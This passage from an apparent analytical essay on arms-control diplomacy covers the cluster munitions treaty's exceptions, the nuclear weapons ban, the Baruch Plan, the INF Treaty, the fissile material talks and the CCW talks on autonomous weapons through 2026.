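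A few sensor-fuzed weapons meet the Dublin criteria, including the German SMArt 155, an artillery shell with two submunitions that search for individual vehicles, and the French-Swedish BONUS. The criteria at least dealt with the two reasons for the ban, the wide area of effect and the duds, whereas the American proposal on landmines would have relabelled a mine that still killed whoever walked past. However, they cover only a weapon's design, not how often it fails in combat, and the SMArt 155 had not yet been used in combat.

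Article 21 was more controversial. It lets parties take part in military operations with states outside the treaty, even if those states might use cluster munitions. A party's own forces may not use the weapons, or "expressly request" their use when they alone control the choice of munitions. Britain had also wanted a clause that would let it host foreign forces that kept cluster munitions, because it was legally responsible for American bases on its territory. Many delegations saw the clause as a way round the ban, and the conference's president, Irish ambassador Dáithí O'Ceallaigh, removed it.

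That left the question of the bases unresolved. In June 2008 one British minister told Parliament that the United States would have to remove its stocks within eight years, but two days later another said the treaty did not require this. Denmark read Article 21 as giving no reason to press for removal.

The allies did not get a transition period. Germany, Denmark, Finland, Japan, Switzerland and Sweden asked for one, according to the Cluster Munition Coalition (2008), but O'Ceallaigh judged that opposition to it was too broad. Britain gave up its other demands too. It had fought to keep the M73, a submunition that its Apache helicopters fired in rockets, until Prime Minister Gordon Brown announced on 28 May that Britain would support a ban on every cluster bomb in its service. Retired generals had called for this in *The Times* nine days earlier. On 30 May, 107 governments adopted the treaty.

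The concessions seem to have been very valuable. Handicap International's *Wichtigste Erkenntnisse Streubomben-Monitor 2026* (2026), which summarises the campaign's annual monitoring report, says that parties have destroyed 179 million submunitions. According to Article 36's *Anti-cluster bomb norm shows strength at UN talks*, Britain had held 39 million and Germany 67 million, so two of the governments that bargained hardest for exceptions account for well over half of the total. Britain might have signed without Article 21, but Borrie describes joint operations and bases as almost the last issue settled. The Irish also feared that other allies with stockpiles would hesitate if Britain stayed out.

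### The protocol that failed in 2011

Bent Wigotski, the Danish ambassador who chaired the CCW's talks, told the Arms Control Association in 2008 that countries with more than 90% of the world's stockpiles of cluster munitions had stayed out of the Oslo process and did not intend to join. The United States alone had over 700 million submunitions.

Those countries preferred the CCW, which had agreed in November 2007 to "negotiate a proposal" on cluster munitions. Borrie thinks it would not have agreed even to this without the competition from Oslo. A draft followed four years later. According to The Christian Century's *Humanitarian concerns stall cluster bomb accord*, it required states to destroy cluster munitions made before 1980 but allowed newer ones that had either a failure rate of 1% or less or a single safeguard. The United States, Russia, China, India and Israel supported it.

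The United Nations' *Summary record of the 6th meeting* (2011) covers the last afternoon, 25 November. The French delegate, whose country had joined the Oslo treaty, argued that the protocol would affect four to five times as many weapons as that treaty alone. Parties to the treaty have since destroyed 179 million submunitions, so that ratio would imply 700 to 900 million for the protocol. Earlier in the meeting, Ecuador's delegate had complained that the draft presented the destruction of obsolete weapons, already due for disposal, as an achievement. If that was right, many countries would have taken part in the protocol, but it would have required very little of them beyond what they already planned to do.

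Opponents also feared that any rule on how to use cluster munitions would imply permission to use them. That afternoon the United States offered to delete the references to use. Costa Rica, speaking for 50 states, rejected the new text partly because it no longer regulated use at all. The offer had also come far too late for anyone to redraft the protocol. When the president asked whether any party opposed adoption, the delegate from Honduras said the question surprised him, since 50 countries had just done so.

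This time the supporters of a ban used the consensus rule to stop a weaker agreement from competing with their own, whereas in the landmine talks of 1996 the rule had protected the states that wanted weak rules. Australia and France supported the Oslo treaty but wanted the protocol as well, and Ireland had been willing to negotiate one that was compatible with the treaty, according to the Oireachtas (2012), the Irish parliament. But the Arms Control Association's *CCW Review Conference Fails to Reach Consensus on Weak Cluster Munitions Protocol* reports that Jakob Kellenberger, president of the International Committee of the Red Cross, warned that the draft went back on existing standards.

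Blocking the modest agreement did not push the major producers towards the ambitious one, because they preferred neither. None of the five has joined the Oslo treaty in the 15 years since, and the CCW's members adopted no further mandate on the subject. Russia and the United States at least had to observe the weaker protocol on landmines, but no comparable treaty limits their cluster munitions. It is hard to judge how much was lost, because Russia's conduct in Ukraine suggests that the mine protocol has restrained it very little.

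### Use since 2022 and Lithuania's withdrawal

Russia has fired old and newly developed cluster munitions in Ukraine since its full-scale invasion in February 2022, and Ukraine has used them too. The United States announced at least seven transfers of cluster munitions to Ukraine between July 2023 and October 2024, according to Human Rights Watch's *Cluster munitions: states should uphold ban treaty* (2025). Iran fired cluster munitions into Israel in 2026, Thailand used them in Cambodia in 2025, and Myanmar continues to use them. A researcher told The National that monitors could not verify allegations that Israel, the United States or both used them in Iran in 2026 (*Wars in Ukraine and Middle East fuel casualties from cluster munitions*, 2026).

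Cluster munitions killed or injured at least 1,063 people in 2025, 927 of them in Ukraine. Human Rights Watch's *Cluster munitions ban treaty under pressure* (2026) finds no confirmed use by any of the treaty's 112 parties since they adopted it. In May 2026, someone used cluster munitions in Mali, which is a party, but investigators do not know who.

Parties may still become involved in other ways. In August 2026 the US State Department told Congress of a plan to move nearly 50,000 American-made cluster munitions from Turkey to Ukraine through private companies, one of them in Bulgaria, according to Handicap International. Bulgaria is a party, and Article 21 does not excuse a party that transfers the weapons itself.

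Lithuania left the cluster munitions treaty on 6 March 2025, the first state to do so, and at least 47 countries condemned the decision. Its government argued that a country on Russia's border should not give up an effective weapon that Russia uses. Most of the states that later left the landmine treaty had hesitated over it from the start, but Lithuania supported action on cluster munitions early and changed its position because its view of Russia changed. In November 2006, before the Oslo process existed, it was one of 25 states that signed a declaration calling for such action.

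### A nuclear ban without the nuclear powers

The campaign against nuclear weapons borrowed the humanitarian argument. Norway, Mexico and Austria hosted conferences in 2013 and 2014 on what a nuclear explosion would do to people, health services and the climate. Participants concluded that no state or international body could cope with the aftermath. Austria then circulated a pledge to close the "legal gap", and more than 120 states endorsed it. The gap was that treaties had banned biological and chemical weapons outright but not nuclear ones. In December 2016 the UN General Assembly voted 113 to 35, with 13 abstentions, to negotiate a prohibition.

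States did not have to endorse a ban to take part, but the mandate had much the same effect as such a requirement because it fixed the outcome in advance. The conference could also decide by vote, so a nuclear-armed government that attended would have had no veto and could have discussed little except its own disarmament. All nine nuclear-armed states stayed away, although they had acted differently from one another before then. The United States and Britain had attended the Vienna conference in 2014. When a UN committee first voted on the mandate, China, India and Pakistan abstained and North Korea voted for it.

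The United States urged its NATO allies to stay away too. Of those allies, only the Netherlands took part, and it cast the single vote against the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons on 7 July 2017, when 122 states voted in favour. The United States, Britain and France announced the same day that they did not intend ever to join. They argued that nuclear deterrence had kept the peace in Europe and North Asia for over 70 years and that the treaty offered no solution to North Korea's weapons.

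The treaty bans the use, threat of use, possession and stationing of nuclear weapons, and any assistance with these. It contains nothing like Article 21. A nuclear-armed state may join before it disarms, but it must take its weapons out of operation at once and destroy them by an agreed deadline.

Participation has grown steadily among states without nuclear weapons. The treaty entered into force in January 2021, and by late 2025 it had 74 parties and another 25 signatories. No NATO member has joined. Sweden voted for the text and then decided not to sign it.

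The treaty has had no visible effect on stockpiles. The world total has fallen from roughly 15,000 warheads in 2017 to about 12,000, but mostly because the United States and Russia have dismantled weapons they had already retired. The number available for military use has hardly changed, and China's arsenal has more than doubled. Doctrine has also moved in the wrong direction. Britain raised the ceiling on its stockpile two months after the treaty took effect, and in 2024 Russia widened the circumstances in which it might use nuclear weapons.

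The evidence from investment is slightly better. ABP, a large Dutch pension fund, announced in 2018 that it would sell its holdings in producers of nuclear weapons, and campaigners count fewer financial institutions backing those companies than in 2017. But other investors can buy the shares, and nobody has shown that the producers find it harder to raise money.

The parties held their first review conference in New York from 30 November to 4 December 2026. Arete News' *Nuclear weapons ban advances victim aid as powers remain outside* (2026) reports that they agreed to set up a mechanism to help victims of nuclear use and testing but did not agree on how to fund it in the long term. Nearly all the states that caused the damage are outside the treaty.

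### Whether prohibition changes the outsiders

| | Landmines | Cluster munitions | Nuclear weapons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entry condition | Endorse a total ban | Endorse the Wellington Declaration | None formally, but the mandate was to negotiate a ban |
| Exceptions | Anti-tank mines, including those with anti-handling devices; small training stocks | Some sensor-fuzed weapons; joint operations with non-parties; small training stocks | None for possession or use |
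| Share of the weapon held by parties | Most major powers' arsenals outside; parties destroyed 55 million mines | Under 10% in 2008 by a Danish estimate; parties destroyed 179 million submunitions | None |
| Conduct of outsiders | Exports rare; four governments have laid new mines in the past two years | Five states used them in 2025–2026; 18 countries produce them or may do so | No use in war since 1945; nine states keep and modernise arsenals |

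Supporters of such bans can point to states that changed their minds. Britain used cluster munitions in Kosovo in 1999 and Iraq in 2003, defended them at the Dublin talks, and then scrapped them all. Some states outside the treaty also changed their behaviour for a while. Weeks after the Dublin talks, the US defence secretary ordered that from 2018 American forces should use only cluster munitions with a failure rate of 1% or less, and Israel announced in 2020 that its last known manufacturer of cluster munitions had stopped production. In December 2025, 25 states outside the treaty voted for the annual UN resolution that supports it. On nuclear weapons, the clearest example is the G20's declaration of November 2022 that their use or threatened use is "inadmissible". Russia, China and the United States all accepted the declaration, five months after the parties to the nuclear ban treaty had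 condemned nuclear threats in similar terms.

The counterargument is that this restraint lasted only while it required little sacrifice. The Pentagon abandoned its 2018 deadline in 2017, before the rule took effect. The United States sent Ukraine cluster munitions once it ran short of shells. Israel signed a three-year contract in September 2025 to make cluster munitions for the American forces, and that December the United States voted against the UN resolution for the first time, joined only by Russia. The G20 statement followed months of Russian nuclear threats, which worried China and India for their own reasons. The absence of nuclear war began 72 years before the nuclear ban treaty, so it cannot count as evidence that the treaty works.

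The sceptics have the stronger argument about states that consider a weapon vital. They explain less well the choices of governments that owned a weapon, could manage without it and cared what their voters and allies thought. Exceptions in the cluster munitions treaty helped persuade several such governments to join, and the treaty's parties have kept to the ban on use, even during a period when states outside it used these weapons.

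No nuclear-armed state was in that position. The governments most like Britain in 2008 are the allies that rely on American nuclear protection, but an exception for joint operations would not be enough for them. Article 21 of the Convention on Cluster Munitions lets a party's troops fight alongside an army that has cluster munitions, whereas a NATO member would need permission to be defended by nuclear weapons. The parties to the nuclear ban treaty have just adopted a declaration against "the fallacy of nuclear deterrence", according to Jiji Press's *1st Nuke Ban Treaty Review Conference Closes with Joint Declaration* (2026).

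## Conditions set before agreement: nuclear control, missiles and fissile material

The countries that wrote the 2017 treaty banning nuclear weapons could do so without the nuclear powers. Rivals who want to limit each other's weapons must both agree, so a precondition set by either can block a deal. Some preconditions concern sequencing, or who must act first. Others involve issue linkage, in which a government refuses to settle one subject until it gets what it wants on another.

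The United States and the Soviet Union disagreed in 1946 about which steps should come first, and they never brought the atomic bomb under joint control. In 1987 the Soviet Union stopped tying a missile treaty to other issues and signed it within ten months. Diplomats tried in 1995 to get around a dispute over existing stocks of nuclear weapons material, but it is still unresolved.

### Control first or prohibition first

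In January 1946 the UN General Assembly set up an Atomic Energy Commission to propose how to eliminate atomic weapons and protect states that complied. Only the United States had the bomb. On 14 June its delegate, Bernard Baruch, presented the American plan. *The Baruch Plan* (Baruch, 1946) proposed an international authority that would own or manage every dangerous atomic activity and license and inspect the rest. One of its first tasks would be to survey the world's uranium and thorium. The United States would stop making bombs and dispose of its existing ones only when this system was in "effective operation" and punishments for violators were in place.

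Baruch also demanded that no state be able to veto those punishments, although the UN Charter gave each of the Security Council's five permanent members that power. He estimated that a country could build a bomb within 12 months of seizing one of the authority's plants, or sooner if it had prepared in secret, which left little time for debate.

The emphasis on punishment was new. The Acheson–Lilienthal Report, which American officials and scientists had completed in March, relied on transparency and cooperation, according to Los Alamos National Laboratory. It also proposed spreading the authority's plants among many countries, so that none would be far ahead if the scheme collapsed.

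The Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, replied on 19 June with a draft convention that reversed the order.

| | American plan | Soviet plan |
|---|---|---|
| First | Set up the authority, survey raw materials and begin inspection | Ban the production, possession and use of atomic weapons |
| Next | Extend control in stages, with penalties that no state can veto | Destroy all existing bombs within three months |
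| Last | The United States stops production and gives up its bombs | Work out measures to enforce the ban, subject to the veto |
| If the process stops halfway | The United States still has its bombs and has learned about Soviet resources | The United States has lost its bombs and cannot check what the Soviet Union is building |

Baruch argued that states had tried simple renunciation before and it had failed. Gromyko drew the opposite lesson from the Geneva Protocol, which banned gas and germ warfare. He told the UN Security Council's *Hundred and Sixth Meeting* (1947) that if governments could agree on that ban, nothing should prevent a quick ban on atomic weapons. But the Protocol had no inspectors, and the Americans did not trust that kind of promise.

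### Why neither side would go first

The last row of the table explains most of the deadlock. Under the Baruch Plan, the Soviet Union would have had to disclose its uranium deposits at the start, while the United States disclosed nothing comparable and kept its bombs. *International Control of Powerful Technology* (Zaidi and Dafoe, 2021) describes this as a hidden American veto, because Washington could have abandoned the process after the early stages with little to lose. Henry Wallace, the US Secretary of Commerce, made the same criticism in 1946, writing that the Soviet Union had only "two cards" to play, American ignorance of its research and American ignorance of its uranium and thorium. The plan would have required it to give up both before the United States decided whether to continue.

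The Soviet sequence was just as one-sided. The United States would have destroyed the weapons that gave it its only clear military advantage over a much larger army in Europe, with no way of knowing whether Soviet scientists had stopped work.

Inspection made the problem worse. Zaidi and Dafoe doubt that any inspection system could have revealed enough to reassure the Americans without revealing so much that Soviet leaders saw it as a threat to their survival. The least each side would accept was therefore more than the other would concede, whichever side acted first.

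Smaller steps might have reduced the risk at each stage. A plan that the State Department presented in Moscow in December 1945 let one stage begin before the previous one had finished. But some steps are hard to divide or reverse. A government that discloses the location of a uranium mine cannot take that information back. And in 1947 the whole American stockpile was still fewer than 20 bombs, so even one hidden weapon would have mattered.

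The Soviet position shifted a little. The Wilson Center's *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan*, by the historian David Holloway, describes cables in which the foreign minister, Vyacheslav Molotov, told Stalin that the Americans were attacking Soviet proposals for saying nothing about international control. On 9 November 1946 Stalin approved adding permanent inspection bodies, though within the Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto. By February 1947 Gromyko was saying that work on control could continue while states concluded the ban, as long as the ban didn't have to wait for it.

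This did not satisfy the Americans, who had enough votes to adopt their own plan. A cable from the Australian Delegation, United Nations (1946) shows that Canada, Britain, China, Brazil and Mexico had backed Baruch's approach on the day Gromyko presented his draft. On 30 December the Commission adopted a report based on the American plan by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining (Kihss, 1946, *U.N. Commission Adopts Baruch Atom Plan, 10-0*). The report then went to the Security Council, where the Soviet Union could block it.

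### The case that no sequence would have worked

Wallace (1946) thought the right order of steps could produce a treaty. In his letter to President Truman, *Achieving an Atmosphere of Mutual Trust and Confidence*, he asked for "a definite sequence of events" and warned that the talks were heading for deadlock. Truman later asked him to resign.

Most of the evidence is against Wallace. Stalin had ordered a crash programme to build a bomb in August 1945, ten months before Baruch spoke. Holloway cites Gromyko, who said forty years later that he was sure Stalin would never have abandoned the project. American support for international control was also weak. Many officials expected their monopoly to last for years and thought they could stay ahead after that. Zaidi and Dafoe conclude that by mid-1946 the administration had given up hope of international control and that both it and the Soviet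 Union were negotiating for propaganda purposes. They call the failure "overdetermined", meaning that several causes would each have been enough to produce it.

If they are right, the preconditions let each government refuse an agreement while appearing to offer the world a plan, but were not what prevented one. The fight over the veto fits this reading. Zaidi and Dafoe think the veto probably had no strategic value, since the only real punishment for a great power that built bombs would have been war, and states can go to war without a vote. Yet Baruch made it a central issue, which allowed Gromyko to object on the respectable ground that the plan violated the UN Charter.

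There are fewer sources for the Soviet side than for the American side, and Gromyko's certainty came with hindsight. Still, it is hard to find a sequence of steps that would have satisfied a leader who wanted his own bomb above all. Zaidi and Dafoe think agreement would have required very different circumstances, such as equal military strength, which would have made a symmetrical bargain easier to find. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025) reports a similar argument by Boudreaux and colleagues that the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 became possible only once the superpowers were vulnerable to each other's weapons.

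### An offer that looked designed to fail

By the late 1970s both superpowers had large nuclear arsenals, but the Soviet Union was ahead in intermediate-range missiles. It had hundreds aimed at Western Europe, including the SS-20, a new mobile missile with three warheads. In response, NATO decided in 1979 both to station 572 American missiles in Europe and to offer talks.

In his speech *Arms Reduction and Nuclear Weapons* (18 November 1981), President Reagan proposed what became known as the zero option. The United States would cancel its planned deployment of new missiles in Europe if the Soviet Union dismantled its SS-20s and two older types of missile. Critics called this unrealistic because the Soviet Union would be scrapping missiles it had already deployed in exchange for American missiles that were not yet in place. They suspected that the administration wanted a refusal, which would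 make it easier to justify the new missiles to European voters.

The zero option was a maximal demand, but Reagan did not make it a precondition. In a March 1983 interview, kept by the Reagan Library, he said that zero was the goal and that he had always promised to negotiate on "any legitimate proposal". By then he had also made an interim offer that would have left some missiles on both sides. In July 1982 the chief negotiators, Paul Nitze and Yuli Kvitsinsky, had privately worked out a more modest deal that allowed each side 75 launchers in Europe, but both governments rejected it.

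The first American missiles arrived in November 1983, and the Soviet delegation walked out of the talks. Negotiations resumed in 1985, the year Mikhail Gorbachev came to power.

### Reykjavik and the package

In January 1986 Gorbachev proposed eliminating intermediate-range missiles in Europe as part of a plan to abolish all nuclear weapons by 2000. The main obstacle was now his condition that the United States end the Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI), Reagan's research programme for shooting down ballistic missiles. According to *Milestones*, a US State Department history, the talks made no significant progress that year because the Soviets insisted on this condition and the Americans continued the research.

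Reagan and Gorbachev met at Reykjavik, Iceland, in October 1986. They agreed in principle to cut intermediate-range missiles to 100 warheads on each side, with none in Europe, and to halve their strategic arsenals. They also discussed abolishing nuclear weapons altogether. But Gorbachev made the cuts conditional on confining missile defence work to laboratories for ten years. Reagan refused, and they left without an agreement. Edward Rowny, an adviser to Reagan, says in the US Army Corps of Engineers' oral history *Edward L. Rowny* that only this "artificial linkage" prevented an agreement. The link would have seemed less artificial to the Soviets, since a working defence would be most useful against an opponent that had just reduced its missiles.

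Early in 1987, American visitors told Marshal Sergei Akhromeyev, chief of the Soviet General Staff, that the package approach made further progress impossible, according to documents published by the National Security Archive (2019). The physicist Andrei Sakharov, whom Gorbachev had recently released from internal exile, also urged the government to separate the issues. He thought the Soviet Union could overcome a missile defence much more cheaply than the United States could build one.

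On 26 February Gorbachev told the Politburo, "let's untie the package", in minutes also published by the National Security Archive. He said the resumption of Soviet nuclear tests after an 18-month moratorium was working against the Soviet Union, and he wanted to announce the new position before the next round of talks. He announced it two days later. In Geneva the same day, the Soviet negotiator Yuli Vorontsov told Nitze that Moscow still intended to move quickly on strategic weapons and space, according to the US State Department's *Telegram From the Delegation to the Nuclear and Space Talks in Geneva* (1987). The Soviet Union was therefore still pursuing limits on missile defence, but it no longer made a missile treaty conditional on them.

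Reagan said on 3 March that the decision "removes a serious obstacle" (Reagan Library, 1987). His stated aim was still the Reykjavik ceiling of 100 warheads. The two sides agreed on zero later that year, after further disputes over what the treaty should cover.

The Americans had made limits on shorter-range missiles a condition of the agreement. The Soviets wanted to deal with these missiles in separate talks, but Reagan insisted on the condition in a statement on 27 March (Reagan Library, 1987). Gorbachev gave way and agreed to eliminate them as well. Savranskaya and Blanton note in *The Nuclear Abolition Package of 1986 and the Soviet Road to INF* that this meant sacrificing the Oka, one of the Soviet military's most advanced missiles.

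The Soviet Union then objected to 72 West German missiles that carried American warheads, but the United States refused to bargain over an ally's weapons. In August, Chancellor Helmut Kohl promised to scrap the missiles once the superpowers had carried out their treaty. This satisfied the Soviet Union without the United States having to include the missiles in the text.

Reagan and Gorbachev signed the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty on 8 December 1987. It banned all US and Soviet ground-launched missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres, and it gave each side the right to inspect the other's bases. By June 1991 the two countries had destroyed 2,692 missiles, 1,846 of them Soviet and 846 American.

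### How much the zero option proves

The INF Treaty is strong evidence that states can reach agreement without dropping maximal demands. The United States asked to eliminate a whole class of weapons, rejected a compromise, waited six years and got more than it had first requested. If it had ruled out elimination as unrealistic in 1982, the best available result would have been a limit that left missiles in Europe.

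Reagan credited the result to firmness. The Los Angeles Times' *Treaty Fears Groundless, Reagan Says* quotes him as saying that the Soviets negotiated in earnest only "when we showed strength". The deployment did improve the American position. Once the missiles were in Europe, the United States had something to give up, and some of them could hit Soviet territory within minutes, whereas the SS-20 could not reach the United States mainland. That also helps explain why Moscow accepted a treaty under which it destroyed more than twice as many missiles as the United States did.

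But the missiles had been arriving for more than three years when Gorbachev dropped the linkage, so their deployment does not explain the timing. His predecessors had responded to the deployment by walking out of the talks. A different Soviet leader might have kept the linkage for much longer, and the zero option would then look like a clear example of an excessive demand.

A complete ban was also easier to verify than a low ceiling. The 100 warheads agreed at Reykjavik would have let the Soviet Union keep about 33 SS-20s in Asia, along with the crews, spare parts and perhaps factories to support them. Inspectors would have had to count mobile missiles and decide whether each was permitted. Under a complete ban, any missile they found was a violation. Baruch had made the same argument in 1946, saying that if only the international authority could run dangerous plants, any other plant would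 be "an unambiguous danger signal".

However, the demand was maximal only for one narrow class of weapon. The treaty left out missile defence and strategic weapons, which made up most of both arsenals. Gorbachev had to give up his plan for nuclear abolition to get the treaty. It is hard to say whether the total ban on one class of weapon or the exclusion of nearly everything else mattered more. The superpowers signed a separate treaty on strategic weapons in 1991. The United States never built the space-based shield that Gorbachev had tried to stop at Reykjavik.

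The INF Treaty lasted until August 2019, when the United States withdrew after accusing Russia of deploying a banned cruise missile.

### A mandate that postponed the argument

Negotiators on fissile material, the plutonium and highly enriched uranium used in nuclear weapons, tried to avoid a precondition by leaving the disputed point open. In 1993 the UN General Assembly called for a treaty to ban the production of fissile material for weapons, and the Conference on Disarmament asked the Canadian ambassador Gerald Shannon to find a mandate that all its members could accept.

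They disagreed over whether the treaty should cover existing material. UNIDIR (2023), the UN's disarmament research institute, explains that even the common name "cut-off treaty" raised this question, because ending production does not reduce existing stocks. The Acronym Institute's *Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty* (1995) reports that Pakistan, Algeria, Iran and Egypt wanted the mandate to mention stocks explicitly. The five recognised nuclear powers and India replied that the General Assembly's resolution covered only future production.

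In March 1995, *The Shannon Mandate* (Shannon, 1995) proposed talks on a treaty that would end the making of fissile material for weapons, treat all states alike and be "internationally and effectively verifiable". It recorded the members' disagreement about past production and stated that the mandate "does not preclude any delegation" from raising the subject. All the members accepted this wording, which let both camps agree without conceding anything. The deferral clauses in the talks on autonomous weapons did the same, but they left open the legal form of an agreement rather than what it would cover.

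The mandate gave states the right to raise the subject of fissile material stocks, which is much weaker than a promise to include them. Because the nuclear powers had conceded nothing, a state that cared about stocks could expect to argue in the committee for including them and lose. The mandate had postponed the dispute to a stage when it would be just as hard to settle and each side would have more to lose.

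The conference's procedures made agreement even harder. The conference decides by consensus and must set up its negotiating committees again each year, so a reluctant state can object every January without having to break off talks. Members also linked the treaty to other subjects. Several non-aligned countries wanted parallel talks on nuclear disarmament, and China later wanted parallel talks on weapons in space.

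The committee was not created until 11 August 1998, three months after India and Pakistan tested nuclear weapons. The Acronym Institute reproduces the decision, which was based on Shannon's report. The committee met for a few weeks before the annual session ended, and in 1999 the members could not agree to revive it. In 2006 the United States proposed a new mandate, printed in CNS's *NPT Briefing Book* (2010), that left out the words "internationally and effectively verifiable". This removed one of the few points Shannon had settled, and the Obama administration restored it in 2009.

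### Pakistan's reasons

In May 2009 the conference adopted a programme of work that included negotiations under the Shannon mandate. Pakistan accepted it, then blocked the procedural decisions needed to carry it out. It has since said that the mandate's ambiguity is no longer good enough and that any treaty must deal with existing stocks.

Pakistan's main argument is that India has more fissile material, and that a ban on future production would freeze the difference. At American urging, the countries that control nuclear exports exempted India from their usual restrictions in 2008. India could then import uranium for its civilian reactors and save its own for weapons. Pakistan asked for similar treatment and did not get it. It also relies on nuclear weapons to offset India's larger army.

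Pakistan presents this as a matter of principle partly out of self-interest. It has used the delay to expand its production, and independent estimates put its arsenal at roughly the same size as India's. But India also has a large stock of plutonium from power reactors outside international inspection, which it could use in weapons, so Pakistan's concern about stocks is not merely a pretext.

The nuclear powers' position also served their own interests. By 1996 the United States, Russia, Britain and France had ended production for weapons, and China was widely believed to have done so. A ban on future production would therefore have required little of them, while a treaty covering existing stocks would have applied to the hundreds of tonnes they already held. Most of the changes required by the proposed treaty would have fallen on India, Pakistan and Israel. Other states that were unenthusiastic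 about the treaty could let Pakistan take the blame for the deadlock.

The General Assembly convened expert groups on the treaty in 2014 and 2017, but neither could negotiate. In August 2026 Pakistan took over the conference's presidency, which rotates among its 65 members. Dawn's *Pakistan Assumes Presidency of UN Disarmament Conference* (2026) reports that Pakistan's main task would be the annual report and the accompanying UN resolution. Thirty-one years after Shannon's report, there was still no treaty. The wider setting was no more promising, as the Arms Control Association's *2026 NPT Review Conference Stymied by Disputes* (2026) recorded that spring. Six months later, Khotcholava's *The fault lines that persist six months on* (2026) found states still divided over disarmament.

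### Which conditions governments gave up

The clearest difference between these cases is what delay did to the government that set the condition.

| Condition | Set by | Effect of delay on that government | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control and penalties before disarmament | United States, 1946 | Kept a monopoly it expected to last | Held; no agreement |
| Prohibition before control | Soviet Union, 1946 | Gained time to build a bomb | Held; no agreement |
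| Limits on missile defence before missile cuts | Soviet Union, 1986 | Faced American missiles in Europe, while SDI continued | Dropped in 1987 |
| Shorter-range missiles in the same treaty | United States, 1987 | Lost little, since it had none of its own deployed | Held; the Soviet Union accepted |
| Existing stocks within the treaty's scope | Pakistan, since 2009 | Could go on producing material | Held; no negotiation |

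Waiting served Stalin well, since the Soviet Union tested its first bomb in August 1949, and it has served Pakistan too. Gorbachev's linkage lost him a treaty he wanted and did nothing to stop the American research. This fits Fearon's argument that governments hold out longer when delay harms them less. However, five conditions are too few to establish a rule, and earlier Soviet governments faced some of the same harms without giving way.

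A condition also seems easier to drop when the government can pursue the same aim elsewhere. Gorbachev could keep arguing about missile defence in the parallel talks on space weapons, and a later Soviet government could have refused to cut strategic missiles if the United States had deployed a defence system. Pakistan would have no such second chance. If it signed a ban on future production, it would give up its main means of catching up with India, and India would have little reason to discuss stocks afterwards. A promise of later talks would not change that, so to persuade Pakistan, an offer would probably have to cover India's stocks in the treaty itself or compensate Pakistan in some other way.

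## Leaving the legal form undecided: the autonomous weapons talks

The parties to the CCW have discussed autonomous weapons since 2014 without deciding whether they want a treaty. They have kept opposing camps in the talks by leaving the main dispute for later, as Shannon did for fissile material. In November 2026 they could have opened treaty negotiations, but they gave their experts another two years.

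### From "discuss" to "elaborate"

A mandate's operative wording limits what a group of experts can produce. Over 13 years, the wording on autonomous weapons has very slowly become more ambitious.

| Year | Operative words | What the experts could do |
|---|---|---|
| 2013 | "discuss the questions related to emerging technologies" | Hold informal meetings, with no duty to agree |
| 2016 | "explore and agree on possible recommendations" | Recommend options to the parties |
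| 2019 | "clarification, consideration and development of aspects of the normative and operational framework" | Work on rules of an unspecified kind |
| 2021 | "consider proposals and elaborate, by consensus, possible measures" | Draft individual measures |
| 2023 | "formulate, by consensus, a set of elements of an instrument" | Draft the contents of an instrument, "without prejudging its nature" |
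| 2026 | "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument" | Draft the instrument and recommend its legal form |

The 2013 mandate led to informal meetings in 2014, 2015 and 2016, according to Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems*. These meetings produced reports but no commitments. In December 2016 the parties decided, in the UN's *Final Document of the Fifth Review Conference* (2016), to set up a formal Group of Governmental Experts open to all of them. The new group could make recommendations, but only by consensus, so a state that disliked the direction of the talks could now block a recommendation.

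In 2019 the group agreed on 11 guiding principles, including that international humanitarian law (the law of armed conflict) applies fully to autonomous weapons and that humans remain responsible for using them. Few governments had to change anything to accept these. Governments disagreed about the next step, a "normative and operational framework", which could have meant a treaty, a code of conduct or a manual. In *Russia and US continue to block concrete measures*, Reaching Critical Will, a disarmament group that monitors the convention, describes a session that ran until three in the morning. The United States and Russia objected to a text that named human control as a critical issue, and Russia also objected to the possible development of a framework.

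The 2021 mandate (reproduced in UN 2022) let the experts draft measures. Their first draft, in July 2022, contained many elements of a legal response, and most delegations supported it. *Road to nowhere* (Acheson 2022) calls the version they finally adopted "hollowed out".

According to Reaching Critical Will, the parties added the word "instrument" in November 2023, in discussions that campaigners could not follow. Opponents of a treaty could accept the word because the phrase "without prejudging its nature" left the legal form open. The Dutch government, whose ambassador Robert in den Bosch chaired the group, noted that this was the group's first three-year mandate and that the parties hoped for a result before the end of 2025.

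The group needed the full three years. In September 2025, Brazil told the group on behalf of 42 states that the chair's draft was already a "sufficient basis for negotiations", according to Automated Decision Research's *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026). The 42 states also submitted their statement to the parties' annual meeting that November. Reaching Critical Will reports that the meeting skipped its general debate and lasted 31 minutes.

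### Prohibit some weapons, restrict the rest

Most supporters of a treaty want it to have two tiers. The first would prohibit autonomous weapons that nobody could use lawfully, such as those whose effects the user cannot predict or limit. The second would allow all others but limit what they may attack, where, for how long and on what scale, and require that a person be able to stop them.

A ship's defence system that shoots down incoming missiles over open sea, with a crew ready to switch it off, would be restricted but not banned. A drone that searches a city for people to kill would be illegal under the version the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) prefers, which also prohibits autonomous weapons that target people. Other supporters of two tiers may disagree about which weapons to ban and which to restrict.

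The narrower prohibition is already a compromise. When the campaign against "killer robots" began in 2013, it called for a ban on all fully autonomous weapons. Dropping that demand has led many governments to support a treaty, including several with large arms industries. The United States and Russia still do not, because they object to any new legal limits, however narrow.

At a meeting in September 2026 to prepare for the review conference, the Russian delegate said Russia saw no convincing argument for additional restrictions or prohibitions and thought autonomous weapons could reduce harm to civilians, according to an automatic transcript (the UN's *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*). Russia accepted that humans must control the weapons but wanted each state to decide how. India likewise warned against stigmatising new technologies.

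### What the experts agreed in September 2026

The expert group adopted its final report on 4 September. In den Bosch called it "a monumental result", and American delegates were pleased that it contained an agreed description of the weapons, which the group had tried for years to reach.

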